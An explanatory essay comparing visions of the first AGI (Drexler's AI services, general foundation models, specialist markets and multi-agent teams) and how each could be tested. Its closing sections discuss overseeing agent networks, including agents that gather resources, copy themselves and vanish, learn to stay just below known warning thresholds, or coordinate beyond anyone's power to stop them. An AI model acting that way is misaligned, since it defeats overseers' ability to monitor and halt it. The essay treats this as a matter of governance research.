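*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a well-known forerunner of the patchwork hypothesis. Drexler proposed thinking about "comprehensive AI services" instead of the single, self-improving agent with its own goals that writers on superintelligence had usually imagined. Companies would keep automating one task after another, including those in AI research, until AI services could design, train and test new AI services.

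In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services. If no service exists for a task, the development services can create one. A patchwork AGI, by contrast, already has the skills it needs, spread across its members.

One of Drexler's examples is a translation service, which might contain a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology but would use it only to translate. The service also wouldn't need to include the software that trained it. Drexler expected high-level services to arrive before any AGI agent, and thought such an agent would then add little of value.

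The economist Robin Hanson supported this view in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019). He had already argued that one AI system was unlikely to leap ahead of all others, because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He saw Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, that separate firms could supply many narrow services and that a service with a narrow task is unlikely to take over the world to complete it. Hanson begins with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would leave a few giant firms running everything. The cost of training a frontier model makes such concentration more plausible for AI than for most industries.

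Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called its ideas important but doubted many of its conclusions.

The most useful later reply is Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report. Barnett points out that Drexler didn't discuss foundation models, which developers train once on general data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. If each kind of task needed a separate model that cost $1 trillion to train, automating 100 kinds would cost $100 trillion. If a general model instead cost $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each kind of task, the total would be about $1.1 trillion.

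With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others over decades. If they relied on a general model instead, they could automate very little until it was ready, and then almost every task would become affordable to automate at about the same time.

Barnett still expects specialized models, because a smaller model adapted to one job costs less to run. But they would come from a few general models, and a flaw in one of those could spread through the whole economy. Harvey, Cursor and Bridgewater have built specialized models by adapting general ones. Barnett expected only a few firms to supply the general models. So far the market is more competitive than that, since several Chinese companies, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish general models that others can retrain.

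In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler applied the services model to large language models and continued to treat general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

### The claim that specialization wins

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think AGI is the wrong goal. They argue that even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but modern computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

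They would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at any task they do and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to do best, and think that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. They compare AI models to organisms and companies, which also have limited resources and tend to do better when they concentrate on a niche.

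Their mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by testing one input after another, without repeating any. For any two such algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function *f* from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, *m* is the number of tests, and *d* is the list of results the algorithm gets. So if every function is equally likely, all these algorithms do equally well on average.

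The same reasoning applies to prediction. Suppose a program sees three values, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible lists of four values. Any given first three values are followed by 0 in one list and by 1 in another, so any guessing rule is right on exactly 8 of the 16 lists.

The result depends on treating all 16 lists as equally likely. If each value instead repeats the one before it 90 percent of the time, a program that always guesses a repeat will be right 90 percent of the time. The tasks people pay for have this kind of structure. Contracts, programs and proofs all involve following definitions, keeping track of exceptions and noticing contradictions, and a model can learn these skills in one field and use them in another.

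The theorem is no evidence for specialists either, because a specialist's learning algorithm does no better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem also compares algorithms, while a general model and a specialist usually come from the same algorithms with different training data, so it can't show whether a model that learns only law will be better at law than one that also learns programming.

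Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. But the tasks people routinely do are finite in number, and they overlap. The paper's main objection to definitions based on human tasks is that "general" is the wrong word for them, which doesn't show that a system meeting those definitions is impossible.

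Their argument about negative transfer, in which tasks compete for the same parameters, is stronger. Bridgewater saw something similar with its six document tasks, but a single model learned all six once each batch of examples contained only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also count a mixture of experts as a form of specialization, because each input uses only some of the parameters. That weakens their prediction about separate models. If specialization inside a model is enough, the first AGI could be one very large mixture of experts, like Kimi K3.

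### Learning together and working apart

A different result from statistics supports learning many things together. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, discuss it as an argument against their own position. It is called Stein's paradox, and it applies to anyone estimating three or more quantities from noisy measurements. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. For *k* measurements *x*ᵢ with an error variance of 1, the best-known alternative uses all of them and replaces each with

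(1 − (*k* − 2) / Σ*x*ⱼ²) *x*ᵢ.

Estimating the quantities jointly gives a lower expected total squared error than estimating each one separately, whatever the true values are. With ten quantities, the separate estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. The joint method reduces this to 2 if all the true values are zero, but it hardly helps if they are far from zero.

The guarantee covers only total error, so the error on any one quantity can still go up. This leaves some room for specialists, since a law firm doesn't benefit if its model gets worse at contracts while improving at nine other tasks.

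El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result ignores the cost of computation and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. A general model trains on a huge, varied collection of text, which makes it harder to find private information or examples planted by an attacker.

The case for specialized models draws on software engineering. Programmers divide large systems into modules with narrow jobs, so that they can test each one separately and give it only the access it needs. The SHA-256 hash function, for example, does a single job, and researchers have been able to study it for decades. Restricting access also limits the damage if an attacker takes over a module, since that module may be unable to reach the internet or the file system.

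Another argument for running weaker models is based on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Under this theory, a weaker worker is still useful when a stronger one is better at everything, because the stronger one has limited time. But the same chips can often run either a weaker or a stronger AI model, so a company could replace the weaker model with another copy of the stronger one. The weaker model is then worth running only if it does more useful work for the same chip time.

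These are mostly reasons to prefer specialized systems, and they don't show which kind of AGI would come first. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks. By that definition, a network of specialists behind a single interface is general.

### Why a laboratory might build a generalist first

The first AGI doesn't have to be the cheapest system for everyday work. A company with a million invoices to sort cares about the cost of each call, but a laboratory checking whether it has built an AGI only has to train the model once and run it on enough tasks to tell. At $100 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

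AI labs also have stronger models than the ones they sell. The hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI published in October came from an unreleased model, and Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4 for a major proof in December. Data on what buyers use doesn't cover what those models can do.

A laboratory might also run a model too expensive for its customers, because faster research would help it build the next model. Drexler would answer that automating research doesn't require a general agent, since separate services could propose designs, run tests and collect feedback. That may be true, but a laboratory that already has a strong general model can give it all those jobs without building a service for each.

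A single model with many skills can also find connections that are hard to find by delegating. The general model that solved Erdős's unit-distance problem used number theory to answer a geometry question. In a network of specialized models, a geometry agent would have had to identify number theory as possibly relevant before delegating to a number theory agent.

### What coordination adds

Proponents of the patchwork view reply that a group can do things no member can. A company, for example, can design and build an airliner, which no employee could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form similar groups and to trade in markets.

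*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of such a market. Each agent was restricted, for example to one tool or to short answers. At every step, the agents that judged they could help bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it and kept any reward for the result.

Suppose a planning agent bids 3 and acts first, then a calculating agent bids 5 and solves the problem for a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives the calculator's 5, so it gains 2. The calculator pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. An agent can therefore earn money from a useful early step even though the reward comes only at the end. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the system creates variations of the rich ones.

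On questions about company filings, the market scored 60 percent and a single agent with all four tools scored 45 percent. In a chip design test that aimed to minimize energy multiplied by delay, the market's result was 9 percent lower than a single agent's.

The headline result in mathematics comes from the best run, in which training raised the market's score from 15.9 to 57.0 percent. One unrestricted agent running the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 51.9 percent, above the market's average of 43.9 percent across runs.

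All the agents in a given market ran the same model with different prompts. The study therefore shows that organizing copies of a model can sometimes get more out of it. It doesn't test whether specialists trained by different companies would work well together.

### Many copies of one model

Google DeepMind used a similar arrangement for its December result in number theory. In some number systems, a number can split into factors in more than one way. Adding √−5 to the whole numbers, for instance, lets 6 factor as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made several predictions about class groups. One is that, in systems built from the square roots of negative numbers, there should be on average exactly two elements that give the identity when five copies are combined.

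DeepMind posted a proof of this prediction on December 2, 2026. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the proof came from Cogentic, a system of many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

Xinzhiyuan's *Google's Hidden Gemini 4 Cracks a Fields-Medal-Level Number Theory Problem* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how the agents work. A coordinator divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents try to prove each one. Some reviewers check the drafts one at a time, while others compare drafts for shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until it is strictly proven. When a draft fails, the system saves any smaller result that passes another check and records dead ends so later agents can avoid them. The coordinator is not allowed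 to guess the answer or favor a line of attack.

The agents first showed that the average could grow only very slowly, then that it stayed below a fixed limit, and finally that it was exactly 2. Pagano worked out the central idea from the finished proof. He turned it into a more general method and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove further results.

The agents in this network are copies of one general model with different instructions, and one company runs them all. Neither Xinzhiyuan nor Radar Digital reports how well Gemini 4 did on the problem without the team, so it's unclear how much the team helped.

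### What testing could reveal

The arrangements differ in how easily anyone could tell that general capability had arrived.

| Form of the first AGI | Where general capability would sit | Who could observe its arrival | Would testing one model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | In the model's parameters | Its developer | Yes, if the tests cover enough kinds of work |
| A few general models with specialists derived from them | Mostly in the general models, with some skills only in the specialists | The developers and the companies that retrain their models, each seeing a part | Partly |
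| A network of independently built specialists | In the agents' combined skills and the way they share work | Operators of the markets or platforms that connect the agents, if they keep records | No |
| A team of copies of one model | In the model and the software that organizes the copies | Whoever runs the team | Only if the test includes the whole team |

If the first AGI were one general model, its developer would probably know it was AGI before anyone else, and outsiders would depend on what the developer told them or let them test. The developer could still fail to notice when the model reached that point if it ran the model with too few tools or too little time.

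If companies build specialists from a few general models, testing those general models would catch flaws that the specialists might inherit. But the tests could underestimate what the specialists can do. Harvey's specialist, for example, passed nearly twice as many legal tasks as Kimi K3, the model it was built from. A full assessment would require combining results from many companies, which have commercial reasons to keep those results private.

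No developer could test a network of independent specialists. A service such as OpenRouter can count the tokens that pass through it, but it usually can't tell whether the work succeeded. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, an early open system where agents supplied by different users work on problems through shared submissions and discussions. Those agents may well run on the same few general models, so EinsteinArena isn't yet a network of independent specialists.

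Some systems already combine models from competing companies. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Pro to work on open mathematical problems. If the three models together could do something that none could do alone, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would all miss it when testing their own models.

A team of copies is easier to test, because the developer can run the same tasks with the team and with a single copy. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for several agent systems. But in November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* announced that Google was making its multi-agent tools available to outside users. Those users could organize the agents in a way Google had never tried.

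For a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network itself. Overseers would look for sudden jumps in the problems it can solve, and for groups of agents that coordinate more closely and gather resources. This would be difficult because agents can copy themselves, create other agents and disappear. Overseers would also have to keep some warning thresholds secret, since a capable agent could learn to stay just below a known limit.

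They also suggest that a network may be easier to regulate than a single model, because regulators could set rules for transactions between agents without having to understand what happens inside a model. They propose linking each agent to a legal owner, keeping records that nobody can alter, and automatically slowing or stopping activity when something looks wrong. These measures require the agents to trade through a market that somebody controls. If agents can find each other and work together on the open internet, there might be nobody with the records or the power to stop them.
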